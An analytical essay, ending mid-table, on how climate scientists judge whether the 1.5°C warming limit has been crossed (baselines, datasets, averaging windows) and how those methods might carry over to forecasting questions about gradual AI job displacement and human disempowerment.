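# How climate science decides that a gradual threshold has been crossed, and what carries over to slow AI outcomes

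## The 1.5°C limit and the slow AI outcomes that pose the same problem

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly 200 countries promised to try to keep global warming to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. In many temperature datasets, 2024 was warmer than that, and 2026 is almost certain to be as well. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that the Copernicus Climate Change Service, which monitors the climate for the European Union, reached this conclusion about 2026 in early November, using data through October. Copernicus also expects the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed 1.5°C. Rohde's *October 2026 Temperature Update* (2026), which uses a separate dataset from the research organisation Berkeley Earth, also calls a 2026 average above 1.5°C virtually certain.

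Climate scientists nevertheless do not regard the limit as crossed. In a January 2026 preprint, *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been exceeded?*, Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues estimated that long-term warming was 1.40°C at the end of 2024 and judged it unlikely to have passed 1.5°C. At the rate they cite for human-caused warming, 0.27°C per decade, two more years would bring it to about 1.45°C, still below the limit.

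The two findings concern different quantities. A single year's temperature combines a slow rise with internal variability, the swings that the climate produces by itself. The best-known swing is El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and the one under way in 2026 is at record strength. Such swings move the yearly average by a few tenths of a degree. A year that is 0.2°C above the trend is therefore as warm as the trend will be about seven years later. The next year may well be closer to the trend again. Berkeley Earth's twelve-month average fell towards the trend through 2025 and early 2026 before it rose again. Scientists call the long-term figure, with these swings averaged out, the warming level. From here on, "crossing" means that the warming level passes the threshold.

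People who forecast the effects of AI face a similar difficulty and have far fewer tools for dealing with it. AI may gradually replace a large share of human work, or take over the functions that give people a say in how their societies run. Neither has to happen on a particular day, and the figures that might reveal either change also rise and fall for other reasons.

### Article 2 and its gaps

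Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement*, a treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), contains the temperature commitment. The parties aim to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" while "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C" above the same levels. Article 1 defines terms such as "Party" and "Conference of the Parties" but does not define the temperature terms. Thorne and colleagues find three ambiguities in the commitment.

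One is the word "pre-industrial". When the parties negotiated the treaty, the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) placed the start of the industrial period, "somewhat arbitrarily", at 1750. But IPCC authors reported temperature change from the average of 1850–1900, because the main global records begin around then. Most scientists now use 1850–1900 as the baseline for measuring change, although industry was well established by that time and had probably warmed the planet slightly already.

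"Global average temperature" also has at least two defensible definitions. Weather stations on land measure air temperature, but most long records at sea are of water temperature. Climate modellers usually use air temperature everywhere. Air and water need not warm at the same rate, so these averages can show different amounts of warming.

The largest gap is in how to measure the level of warming reached. The parties did not say whether warming should be averaged over a year, a decade or longer. They also did not say whether the limit applies to realised warming, which is all the long-term warming that has occurred, or to human-induced warming, which is the part that scientists can attribute to human activity. A run of big volcanic eruptions would make the two differ, because eruptions cool the planet for a few years and so lower realised warming while human-induced warming keeps growing.

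Different choices on these points can move the best estimate by tenths of a degree, and at the present pace the world takes almost four years to warm by one tenth. It is also unclear how a revised estimate of past warming would affect the distance to the limit. Suppose researchers find that the world had warmed by 0.1°C more by 2015 than they believed at the time. On one reading of Article 2, the world is now 0.1°C closer to the limit. On another, the parties meant a certain amount of additional warming beyond the level as scientists understood it in 2015, so the distance has not changed. Thorne and colleagues regard both readings as possible and suggest that the vagueness may have helped make the goal acceptable to every party. If so, the wording helped the negotiators agree but left the choice between readings to whoever later has to judge whether the goal has failed.

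Deciding when warming has passed 1.5°C matters legally. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal agreed by the parties to the Paris Agreement, and found that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe reparations.

### Who monitors, who assesses and who could decide

Copernicus and Berkeley Earth are monitors that collect readings, turn them into a global average and publish it monthly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, draws on several such datasets and has issued an annual statement on the state of the climate since the 1990s. Its figures can look quite different from those for a single month. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase "off the charts"* (2026) gives an average of about 1.47°C for January to September 2026,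 just under the 1.5°C limit, although Copernicus put October alone at 1.75°C.

The IPCC assesses published research for governments in large reports that appear years apart. Its latest report defines global warming as the rise in surface temperature averaged over a period long enough, such as 20 or 30 years, to remove year-to-year variation. Most scientists have this definition in mind when they say that one hot year does not count as crossing the 1.5°C limit, but the parties to the Paris Agreement never wrote it into the treaty.

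As a result, there is no official metric for the crossing, according to Scientific American's *How Will Climate Scientists Know When the World Gets to the 1.5 C Mark?* The WMO convened a team of about ten experts to work out a single method. One of them, Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office, wanted to avoid having some people say that the world is at 1.5°C while others say that it is not. Chris Hewitt of the WMO worried that a purely backward-looking average would reveal the crossing five or ten years late.

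Only the parties to the treaty can officially adopt a method that experts propose. According to Thorne and colleagues, they could do so through a consensus decision at their regular meeting, the Conference of the Parties. Such decisions are rarely legally binding, but they carry authority as guidance on what the treaty means. The parties set a precedent in 2018, when they used one to clarify how countries should report emissions under Article 4. Thorne and colleagues ask the parties to choose a baseline, to choose realised warming, human-induced warming or both, and to decide whether to follow the science as it evolves. When the preprint appeared, the parties had made none of these decisions.

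### How a forecasting question resolves

A forecasting question asks people to put a probability on a stated outcome. Online platforms and prediction markets publish such questions, and once the outcome is known, the platform scores the forecasters or the market pays the winners. A question's resolution is the decision that its answer is yes, no or a given value. To make that decision possible, the question's author describes the outcome, sets a deadline and names a resolution source, which is the dataset, publication or body that determines the answer.

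One possible question is whether Copernicus will report, by the end of January 2027, that the average global temperature for 2026 was at least 1.50°C above the 1850–1900 average. A judge only needs to look up one number to answer it, so people who disagree about climate policy will still reach the same answer.

The question most people care about, "Will the world pass 1.5°C by 2030?", is nearly useless as worded because it doesn't specify a baseline, a dataset or an averaging period. The judge would have to choose them, and any of these choices could change the answer from yes to no. Some choices would also delay the answer past 2030, since a twenty-year average centred on that year requires data up to about 2040. Forecasters who anticipated these choices would start to predict the judge's preferences instead of the climate. If the judge annulled the question, nobody would learn whose forecasts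 were good.

Elections and rocket launches rarely cause this trouble, because each has a date and a public record. An outcome that builds up over years has neither, so whoever writes the question must construct a substitute, and every substitute has a drawback. The Copernicus question resolves cleanly because it asks about a single year, but for the same reason a yes would not settle whether the limit has been crossed. A question closer to the real concern takes more judgement to resolve. Much of the skill in writing these questions is in getting close to the real concern without leaving the answer to the judge's discretion.

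### Two slow outcomes

AI displacement here means the replacement of human labour by AI on a scale visible in employment, hours or income. In a hypothetical country, banks, insurers and call centres handle more business every year with fewer clerks. Hardly anyone loses a job, because the firms stop replacing people who leave. After ten years the clerical workforce has halved, and nobody can name the month in which the displacement happened. Over the same decade, a recession and a recovery have each changed total employment by more than AI did in any one year.

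AI disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's influence over the economy, the state or culture as AI takes over their roles. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the best-known account, argues that small increases in AI capability could cause this without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. One of its examples is a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Such a state might still hold elections, and its ministries might run better than before. But its revenue would no longer depend on what citizens earn, so the government would have one less practical reason to listen to them.

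Displacement could lead to disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, describes this as a causal chain: generally capable AI is the hazard, the displacement of human labour is the event, and people's loss of autonomy is the consequence. But calling displacement an "event" obscures that it happens gradually, which makes it hard to date. Either outcome can also occur without the other. A country might lose most of its paid work but keep firm democratic control over the proceeds, or it might keep its officials in their jobs while they approve whatever an AI system recommends. A forecasting question about one outcome is therefore a poor proxy for the other.

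Definitions of disempowerment also tend to include permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent human disempowerment" to mean a permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, together with the loss of any realistic means of restoring it, possibly amid continued prosperity. Permanence fails as a resolution criterion because no judge can establish by a deadline in 2035 that a loss will last for ever, though a permanent loss may well be the right thing to fear. The definition above deliberately uses the weaker word "lasting", but whoever writes the question would still have to specify how long the loss must last.

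### Earlier comparisons between climate and AI

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, already compares slow AI harms to climate change. It contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh likens this accumulation to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the sum may change the climate irreversibly. The paper's diagram resembles a temperature record, with local recoveries along a worsening trend. However, the diagram is schematic and plots no measured quantity, so it provides no threshold that anyone could check had been crossed.

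Other work addresses the measurement problem more directly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that harms from repeated everyday use are hard to assess because they can develop without any single event that clearly violates a requirement. Kulveit and colleagues list among their research priorities the search for thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses that list and adds that methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects, once researchers have a formal definition of it, which they currently lack.

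There is also some doubt that the AI trend will continue. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Climate scientists expect more emissions to bring more warming because the physics is well understood. Someone writing a question about AI displacement has no comparable assurance that the indicator will keep moving in one direction.

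The institutional parallel with climate science is further advanced. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A trade-press headline called it an "IPCC for AI" (*UN Launches "IPCC for AI" to Bridge Global Divide and Scientific Consensus*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the scientific bodies for climate and biodiversity, whose authority depends on balancing scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Its seven domains cover economic effects, democracy and human autonomy, among other subjects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel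 releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Hewitt has the same worry about discovering too late that warming has passed 1.5°C.

So AI now has something like an assessor, but it has no counterpart to Article 2, because no treaty sets a level of displacement or disempowerment that states have promised to stay below. Earlier comparisons mostly only point out the similarity, so the detailed comparison that follows is largely new analysis.

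To judge whether a gradual threshold has been crossed, climate scientists use an agreed baseline and indicator, averages over decades, ways to estimate the present level without waiting decades for more data, methods for attributing a change to its cause, and a calibrated vocabulary for stating confidence. Tipping points, temporary overshoot of a limit and the failed attempt to declare an Anthropocene epoch show where these tools are hard to apply. Each tool works only under certain conditions, so it can help with a question about AI only if displacement or disempowerment meets those conditions.

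## Choosing the baseline and the dataset

Research groups estimate the planet's temperature from millions of local readings, and their methods differ. For 2024, Copernicus put it at 1.60°C above the 1850–1900 average and WMO at 1.55°C. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, apply the IPCC's method to new data each year. They first put 2024 at 1.52°C and have since revised it to 1.51°C. A Korean news report on WMO's latest update, 정 (2026), *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나*, gives WMO's figures for 2024 and 2025, each with a margin of ±0.13°C. WMO's *State of the Climate Update* (2026) covers this year only up to September.

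| Warming above 1850–1900, °C | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 1.60 | 1.47 | about 1.6 (early December) |
| WMO | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.47 (January–September) |
| IPCC method | 1.52, revised to 1.51 | 1.39 | not yet published |

The three institutions differ on the level by 0.08 or 0.09°C, but all of them have 2025 cooler than 2024 by 0.12 or 0.13°C. Because the gap is nearly the same in both years, it probably comes more from differences in definition and in estimates of nineteenth-century temperatures than from disagreement about recent weather.

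The two figures for 2026 are further apart because the WMO figure leaves out the hottest months. Xinhua reported that Copernicus, using data through October, gave 2026 about a 20% chance of matching 2024. November then reached 2.05°C, the first month above 2°C in the Copernicus record, and Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, puts 2026 level with 2024. He adds that datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1°C, so some may not show a month above 2°C.

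Small differences between datasets also affect rankings. Before November's heat, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), a Carbon Brief analysis, put the odds of 2026 becoming the warmest year on record at 97% in Berkeley Earth's dataset and below 20% in the Copernicus one. A forecaster would have needed to know which dataset counted before giving a probability of a record year.

### From readings to a global average

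Weather stations measure temperature on land. At sea, crews have measured it in buckets of hauled-up water since the 1850s, ships began taking readings in their engine rooms in the 1930s, and much of the measuring has recently shifted to buoys. Each method gives slightly different readings, so a change of method can be mistaken for a change in the climate.

Climatologists then correct the records for such changes, a step they call homogenisation. On land, most groups compare each station's monthly record with those of its neighbours. If one station suddenly starts reading half a degree lower than its neighbours and stays there, someone has probably moved it or replaced the thermometer, and the group adjusts the record at that point. It repeats the comparison until no significant jumps remain. According to Thorne and colleagues, these corrections generally raise the estimate of long-term warming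 over land by 0.1 to 0.2°C. They work less well where stations are sparse, or where a whole country changed its instruments at about the same time. Ship records are even harder to correct, because many logs do not identify the vessel, so nobody can track its particular errors from one reading to the next.

The groups then convert temperatures into anomalies, which are differences from a place's own average over a reference period. A mountain station may be ten degrees colder than one in the valley below, but in a warm month both will usually be above their own averages by similar amounts. One station's anomaly can therefore represent a wider area, and the global average does not jump whenever a cold station closes.

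Large areas still have no readings. Many groups fill them with an average of nearby observations, weighted by how closely temperatures at that distance usually move together. One team used a neural network adapted from a method for repairing damaged photographs. Filling the gaps tends to raise the estimate of long-term warming, partly because the Arctic has few stations and has warmed quickly. How a group treats places where sea ice has melted can alone change the estimate by up to 0.1°C.

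Copernicus works differently. Its dataset, ERA5, is a reanalysis, which means that a weather model combines observations of many kinds into a complete picture of the atmosphere. A reanalysis can deliver a global figure within days, but ERA5 begins in 1940 and so contains no nineteenth-century baseline. Copernicus has to take the missing part from longer records:

warming in a given year = (that year − modern average) + (modern average − 1850–1900 average)

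Satellites and thousands of stations measure how much warmer a year is than the 1981–2010 average. Estimates of how much the world had already warmed between the pre-industrial baseline and 1981–2010 depend on old and patchy data. To compare six datasets, Hausfather lines them up on their 1981–2010 averages and adds 0.67°C for the earlier warming, the mean of three long records. One of these, HadCRUT5, produced by the UK's Met Office and the University of East Anglia, puts the earlier warming at 0.71°C. Its predecessor, HadCRUT4, put it at 0.60°C. A year 0.85°C warmer than 1981–2010 would therefore come out at 1.45°C using the HadCRUT4 figure, 1.52°C using Hausfather's or 1.56°C using HadCRUT5's, even if everyone agreed on the 0.85°C.

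### Why 1850–1900 stands in for pre-industrial

An earlier baseline would be closer to the wording of the Paris Agreement, but the earlier measurements are much worse. Before 1850, nearly all land stations were in Europe. Berkeley Earth's land record goes back to 1750, but it has at most 239 stations for any year before 1850. Between 1800 and 1850, the uncertainty in a single year's figure is about 0.6°C, several times the uncertainty for a modern year.

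The early nineteenth century also had unusually large and frequent volcanic eruptions, so although industry was smaller then, temperatures were not typical of the pre-industrial world. In 1850–1900 the effects of volcanoes and the sun were close to their average for the preceding thousand years, but humans were already influencing the climate. Greenhouse gases were adding 0.33 watts of heating per square metre relative to 1750, and other human influences, mainly air pollution and changes in land use, offset a little under half of that.

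The IPCC estimates that the world warmed by 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, with a range from 0.1°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming. Moving the baseline back to 1750 would therefore add about 0.1°C to every figure for global warming, and more than that to the uncertainty. It would also raise the long-term level from about 1.4°C to about the 1.5°C limit without any change in the climate itself. Thorne and colleagues recommend keeping 1850–1900 for now. That seems right for anyone who has to date a crossing, because a small bias that everybody shares does less harm than a baseline that may move with each new study of the eighteenth century.

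### Air or water over the ocean

Article 2 also leaves open whether to use air or water temperatures at sea. In climate models, the air just above the ocean warms 2 to 12% more than the surface water. Reanalyses also show the air warming more, but they calculate the exchange of heat between sea and air with much the same equations as the models, so this result adds little evidence.

The few global observations available suggest instead that the water has warmed slightly faster than the air, but they are also uncertain. Ships have become taller over the decades, so their thermometers sit higher above the waves, and researchers correct for this with assumptions similar to those in the models. The comparison is also partly circular, because several groups adjusted their water temperatures using air temperatures that ships recorded at night, when the sun does not heat the deck.

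The IPCC could not determine whether surface air temperature warms faster than the measure that combines air and sea surface temperatures, so it widened the uncertainty by 10% of the warming in each direction. At 1.4°C, this is 0.14°C either way, or about five years of warming at the present rate. Further research may narrow the uncertainty, but a forecasting question that must resolve before then has to state which measure it uses.

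### Shared data behind the agreement

When several datasets give similar answers, it is tempting to treat each as a separate witness. Many of them start from the same material, as Thorne and colleagues show by listing the components of each:

| Dataset | Sea temperatures | Land temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | HadSST4 | CRUTEM5 |
| Berkeley Earth | HadSST4 | Berkeley Earth |
| NASA GISTEMP | ERSSTv5 | GHCNv4 |
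| NOAAGlobalTemp | ERSSTv6 | GHCNv4 |
| DCENT-I | DCSST | DCLSAT |

The first four records contain only two histories of sea surface temperature (ERSSTv6 is an update of ERSSTv5 that leaves the global average unchanged). NASA and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, also share their land data. Reanalyses such as ERA5 take their nineteenth-century values from the longer records, so they do not add a third history of that period. Nearly all groups also use the same reconstruction of sea ice for the years before satellites. Its Antarctic portion is based partly on a German climatology for 1929–1939 that showed the farthest known extent of the ice.

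Some of the agreement between datasets was accidental. Until recently, some groups happened to combine land records that showed more warming with sea records that showed less, while others did the opposite, so the differences partly offset each other. When Thorne and colleagues swapped the land and sea components of HadCRUT5 and NOAA's dataset, the spread between the results grew considerably.

Coastal stations provide an independent check on the sea records, and they imply that the water in 1850–1900 was a couple of tenths of a degree cooler than the older records show. DCSST, a newer record that uses coastal stations to correct the ship data, also shows substantially cooler water in that period, and a cooler baseline means more warming since. If other groups adopt its approach, the official figures could rise again by a tenth of a degree or so. These doubts are too small to threaten the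 finding that the world has warmed, but they make three datasets at 1.52°C much weaker evidence of having passed 1.5°C than three independent measurements would be.

### A revision that moves the limit but not the damage

Before the Paris Agreement, new versions of the datasets changed estimates of past warming by hundredths of a degree from one IPCC report to the next, and hardly anyone remarked on it. Then better corrections and better coverage of the Arctic raised the estimate by about a tenth of a degree, in a revision that included the move from HadCRUT4 to HadCRUT5. Thorne and colleagues work through an example in which this increase does not bring a danger associated with 1.5°C a tenth of a degree closer.

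Researchers usually study the effects of warming relative to a recent period, because records of floods or harvests rarely go back to 1850. Suppose they find that an impact sets in at 0.90°C above the 1981–2010 average. In HadCRUT4, that period was 0.60°C warmer than 1850–1900, so the impact sets in at 1.50°C above 1850–1900. In HadCRUT5, the difference is 0.71°C, so the figure becomes 1.61°C. Switching to HadCRUT5 also raises the estimate of today's warming by 0.11°C, so the further warming needed to reach the impact doesn't change.

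The example holds only for revisions to the distant past. If researchers discover that the world has warmed more since 1981–2010 than they thought, the impact really is nearer. The IPCC's latest assessment also found that many risks begin at lower temperatures than its previous one concluded, so the impact may be nearer for that reason too.

If the parties to the treaty follow the latest science, an upward revision to the estimate of past warming means the world will cross a numerical limit sooner. The revision can do this without changing the damage that people associate with the limit, so someone who asks when the world will pass 1.5°C should decide whether the concern is the treaty limit or the damage.

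Revisions can also lower estimates of past warming. Forster and colleagues report in their 2026 update that a newer version of HadCRUT5 did so slightly, which is partly why their estimate of human-induced warming rose by less over the year than its underlying rate would imply. If a question's author sets a threshold within a few hundredths of a degree of the current reading, a new version of a dataset can therefore determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

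### What a pre-AI baseline could be

The climate baseline works because people were already measuring temperature while the human influence was weak, and because 51 years is long enough to average out El Niños and most volcanic eruptions. Measurements are easy to find for AI displacement, because many governments have counted jobs, hours and wages for decades, far more thoroughly than 19th-century ships measured temperatures in the Pacific. Finding a suitable baseline period is harder, and there are at least three candidates.

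One possible baseline is the period just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is closest to when the cause appeared, but employers in many countries were then hiring unusually fast after the pandemic. Some of that hiring would have faded without AI, so a fall from 2022 partly measures the end of a boom. Another is a period before the pandemic, such as 2015–2019. It was calmer, but the comparison then includes everything the pandemic changed, from early retirement to online shopping. The third option is to extend the earlier trend and measure how far the actual figures depart from it. This allows for occupations that were already shrinking, but the projected trend depends on which years one fits and becomes less certain every year.

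The choice of baseline can change the answer to a forecasting question. In an invented example, an occupation averaged 940,000 workers in 2015–2019 and was losing 5,000 a year. A boom lifted it to 1,000,000 in 2022, and by 2030 it has 860,000. If the question is whether employment has fallen by at least 10%, the answer is yes measured from 2022 (a 14% fall) but no measured from the 2015–2019 average (8.5%). Had the old trend continued, the occupation would have had 875,000 workers in 2030, so employment is less than 2% below trend. The largest of these three figures is about eight times the smallest, whereas moving the climate baseline to 1750 changes a figure of 1.5°C by about 7%.

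A fixed pre-pandemic average is the best default for measuring how far employment has fallen, whatever the cause. It has a clear source, and nobody can refit it later. It is weaker than the 1850–1900 climate baseline, because five years is too short to average out a business cycle and 2015–2019 contained no recession in the United States or most of Europe. A longer period would include a recession but would also reach further into older trends. The trend line is suited to measuring how much of the fall is due to AI, because it estimates what would have happened without AI.

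Revising a measure of AI exposure can change what it measures, a problem that temperature records mostly avoid. Exposure is a rating of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and it depends on whether the researcher imagines a chatbot alone or one connected to a firm's software, and on which year's model they have in mind. When the Met Office replaced HadCRUT4, it got a better estimate of the same quantity, but a new exposure rating selects different occupations. If a question concerns "the most exposed fifth of jobs" and a new rating replaces translators with accountants, employment in the group can cross a threshold without anyone being hired or dismissed.

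Three habits from climate science can be copied immediately: freezing the baseline, stating the threshold as a percentage change, and taking both ends of that change from the same edition of the data. For AI, the frozen baseline has to include the list of occupations as well as the years. A frozen list will miss jobs that AI affects later, but a second question can cover those. If statisticians later raise the whole series by 3%, the percentage change stays the same, while a threshold such as "below 900,000 workers" would require a larger fall. As in the HadCRUT example, using a percentage doesn't protect against a revision that affects only recent years.

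The second habit is using several datasets, and labour economists may be better placed to do this than climatologists. The United States counts employment through separate surveys of households and employers, so agreement between them is meaningful evidence. Agreement between exposure ratings is weaker evidence, because many start from the same task descriptions in O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Before treating several indicators as confirming one another, a question's author should draw up the kind of family tree that Thorne and colleagues made for temperature.

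The last practice is to publish revisions openly, number each version, and keep old editions available. Whoever writes a question can then specify which edition decides it and whether later corrections count. This is worth deciding in advance because official labour income figures keep changing for years after publication.

None of this can yet be applied to disempowerment, because nobody has a long record of how much influence people have over decisions that AI might take over. A record begun now would start after AI had already entered many offices, much as the 1850–1900 baseline starts after industrial coal burning had begun. Some earlier data may be recoverable. In climate science, volunteers and researchers are still digitising old ships' logs, and Thorne and colleagues note that US logs from 1941–1945 alone have yielded millions of new observations. Ministries and courts also keep drafts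 and minutes, which researchers could use to try to reconstruct how often officials changed or rejected recommendations before any came from AI.

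## Averaging over twenty years and the delay it causes

A baseline and a dataset give one temperature for each year, but determining a warming level also requires choosing how many years to average. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), from the physical-science volume of its Sixth Assessment, uses 20. It counts a level as crossed when the average temperature over a 20-year period exceeds it. Forster and colleagues explain that the IPCC dates the crossing to the midpoint of the first such period. Half of the period lies after that date, so measurements alone can't confirm a crossing until about ten years later. In 2021 the IPCC expected the world to cross 1.5°C in the early 2030s under all but its highest-emission scenario. If that is right, the measurements needed to confirm it will be complete in the early 2040s.

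In 2022 the parties to the treaty agreed that their long-term goal is "assessed over a period of decades" (Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler, 2025, *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within...*), but they did not say how many decades.

### Why a hot year or a slow decade can mislead

According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, single months were already more than 1.5°C above the baseline at the peak of the 2015–16 El Niño. Under a rule based on single months, the limit would have counted as crossed at about the time the parties adopted it. Single years vary less, but the IPCC estimates that internal variability can still move a year's temperature by about 0.25°C in either direction (5–95% range).

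Some of the warmth in a record year can be temporary, as it was in 2024. That year was 0.27°C warmer than Forster and colleagues expected from the earlier trend, and they attribute about 0.11°C of the difference to El Niño and 0.03°C to an active sun. In climate models with 2024's level of human-induced warming, about one year in six is as warm as 2024. The share rises to one in two among model years that follow an El Niño and have a warm North Atlantic.

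Volcanoes add less regular noise. Most large eruptions cool the planet by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere. The underwater volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai, which erupted in January 2022, also sent up about 150 million tonnes of water vapour, which traps heat. In one set of simulations, the eruption cooled the surface by 0.05°C in 2023 and warmed it by the same amount in 2025, although the uncertainty is about three times as large as either figure.

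Some temperature swings last longer than an El Niño. The surface warmed more slowly between 1998 and 2012 than before or after, and many people took this "hiatus" as a sign that global warming had stalled. The IPCC concluded that the slowdown was temporary and that the ocean kept gaining heat throughout. It expects more slow and fast stretches this century, so even a ten-year average can give the wrong impression of the long-term trend.

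### Where twenty and thirty years came from

Meteorologists were averaging over 30 years long before anyone needed to date a crossing. They use such averages, called climatological normals, to describe the usual weather of a place. The convention goes back to the 1930s, according to Stockholm University. Meteorologists chose 30 years because that was mostly all the data they had when they first made the recommendation, according to WMO guidance cited by AgriAdapt, a European project on farming and climate change. Their aim was to compare places, and people started using normals for prediction only later.

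A 30-year normal represents the background climate well if that climate is stationary, meaning it has no lasting trend. *The Definition of the Standard WMO Climate Normal* (2011) makes this assumption explicit. In a warming world, the normal goes out of date. Countries used to compute normals for non-overlapping 30-year periods such as 1901–1930, and under that system 1961–1990 would have remained the standard until the end of 2020. In 2015, WMO switched to the most recent 30-year period ending in a year divisible by ten.

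The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C kept the 30-year period and centred it on the year in question. The Sixth Assessment shortened the period to 20 years. The IPCC was already using 20-year periods elsewhere, such as its recent reference period of 1995–2014 and its projections for 2021–2040 and 2041–2060. The length used in the crossing rule probably came from these periods, and it makes observed and projected warming easy to compare. Neither length was based on a calculation of how much averaging the noise requires.

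### How late and how uncertain an average is

Such a calculation is simple if the warming level rises by a steady amount r each year and internal variability adds a random departure of typical size σ (its standard deviation). The average of the latest N years describes the middle of those years, so it falls short of the present level:

shortfall = r(N − 1)/2

Averaging also makes warm and cool years partly cancel. If each year's departure is independent of the others, the random error of the average is:

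random error = σ/√N

The mean squared error is the square of the shortfall plus the square of the random error. Its square root is the typical total error in the estimate of today's level.

The table uses the present rate of warming, r = 0.027°C a year, and σ = 0.1°C. Bevacqua and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.08 to 0.15°C in an idealised experiment. The last two columns compare real averages ending in 2025 with Forster and colleagues' estimate of 1.37°C for human-induced warming in that year. The averages are calculated from their yearly and ten-year figures.

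| Years averaged | Shortfall, °C | Random error, °C | Typical total error, °C | Actual average to 2025, °C | Difference from 1.37°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.39 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.45 | +0.08 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.26 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.10 | −0.27 |

A three-year window gives the smallest total error, and a four-year window is almost as good. If σ is 0.15°C, which is closer to what the IPCC's range for single years implies, the best window is four years. As an estimate of today's warming, a 20-year average has about four times the error of a three-year average.

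The shortfall formula fits the real data well. Adding 0.12°C to the average for 2016–2025 gives 1.38°C, and adding 0.26°C to the average for 2006–2025 gives about 1.36°C, both within 0.01°C of the 1.37°C estimated for 2025. This agreement is weaker support for the formula than it looks, because the methods used to estimate the 1.37°C rely on the same temperature records and the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024 raised both averages.

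The IPCC's 20-year average makes sense for a different task, dating a crossing firmly enough that later weather won't overturn it. Once the data for the second half of the window are in, the average doesn't understate the warming at its midpoint, and only random error remains. For a 20-year average this error is about 0.02°C, or less than one year of warming, so the date should be right to within a year or so. A three-year average centred on the crossing would typically misdate it by about two years. Using the older convention of 30 years would reduce the random error by less than 0.005°C and delay confirmation by another five years, so there is little reason to use it here.

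The delay for an N-year average is (N − 1)/2 years however fast the world is warming, but faster warming means a larger temperature rise during the delay. At the present rate, the true level of warming will be about 1.76°C when the latest 20-year average first reaches 1.5°C. Hewitt's complaint in Scientific American about learning of the crossing "five or 10 years" late matches the delays of a ten-year and a 20-year average. Some methods remove the delay, but they have to replace the missing years with a model or a forecast.

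### Years that resemble their neighbours, and a trend that speeds up

Both formulas rest on assumptions that the climate only partly meets. The formula for the random error assumes that years are independent, which they are not, because a warm ocean stays warm for a while. Statisticians call this dependence autocorrelation and measure it by ρ, the correlation between one year's departure and the next. For a long window, autocorrelation multiplies the random error by roughly √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, a 20-year average contains about as much information as seven independent years, and its random error rises from 0.02 to 0.04°C. The best window for estimating the present level is still three or four years, but its typical error rises from 0.06 to 0.08°C.

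The actual three-year average should have been 0.03°C too low but was 0.08°C too high, because 2023 and 2024 were both far above the trend. Copernicus expects the average for the four years ending in 2026 to exceed 1.5°C, so anyone who chose a four-year window because it has the smallest expected error could soon announce that the world had crossed the limit. At the rate that Forster and colleagues give, human-induced warming will be only about 1.40°C. The four-year average is higher because it includes two El Niños, which a longer window would dilute.

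Acceleration matters less for now. The world warmed by about 0.19°C per decade over 1980–2020. The human-induced rate is now 0.27°C per decade, for which Forster and colleagues give a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. The average of the past 20 years falls short of the current level of warming by 0.18°C at the older rate and 0.26°C at the newer one. Correcting for this shortfall therefore requires knowing the current rate, which is uncertain. A rising rate also lifts the average slightly above the level at the midpoint, so the IPCC's rule dates a crossing a little too early. If the rate rose from 0.19 to 0.27°C per decade over 20 years, the error would be under 0.01°C, or about three months.

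### The window an AI indicator needs

Twenty-year averaging works for the climate because the trend changes little over 20 years. AI displacement may not meet that condition. If it does proceed at a steady pace, the same arithmetic gives the best window for estimating its present level. The total error is smallest when N satisfies:

N²(N − 1) = 2(σ/r)²

Only the ratio σ/r matters. It is the number of years that the trend takes to move the indicator by one standard deviation of its noise, and for global temperature it is 3.7. Three invented indicators show how much the answer can vary:

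| Indicator | Trend per year | Noise (σ) | σ/r, years | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical jobs, fast displacement | −5% | 2% | 0.4 | 1 year |
| Clerical jobs, slow displacement | −1% | 2% | 2 | 2 years |
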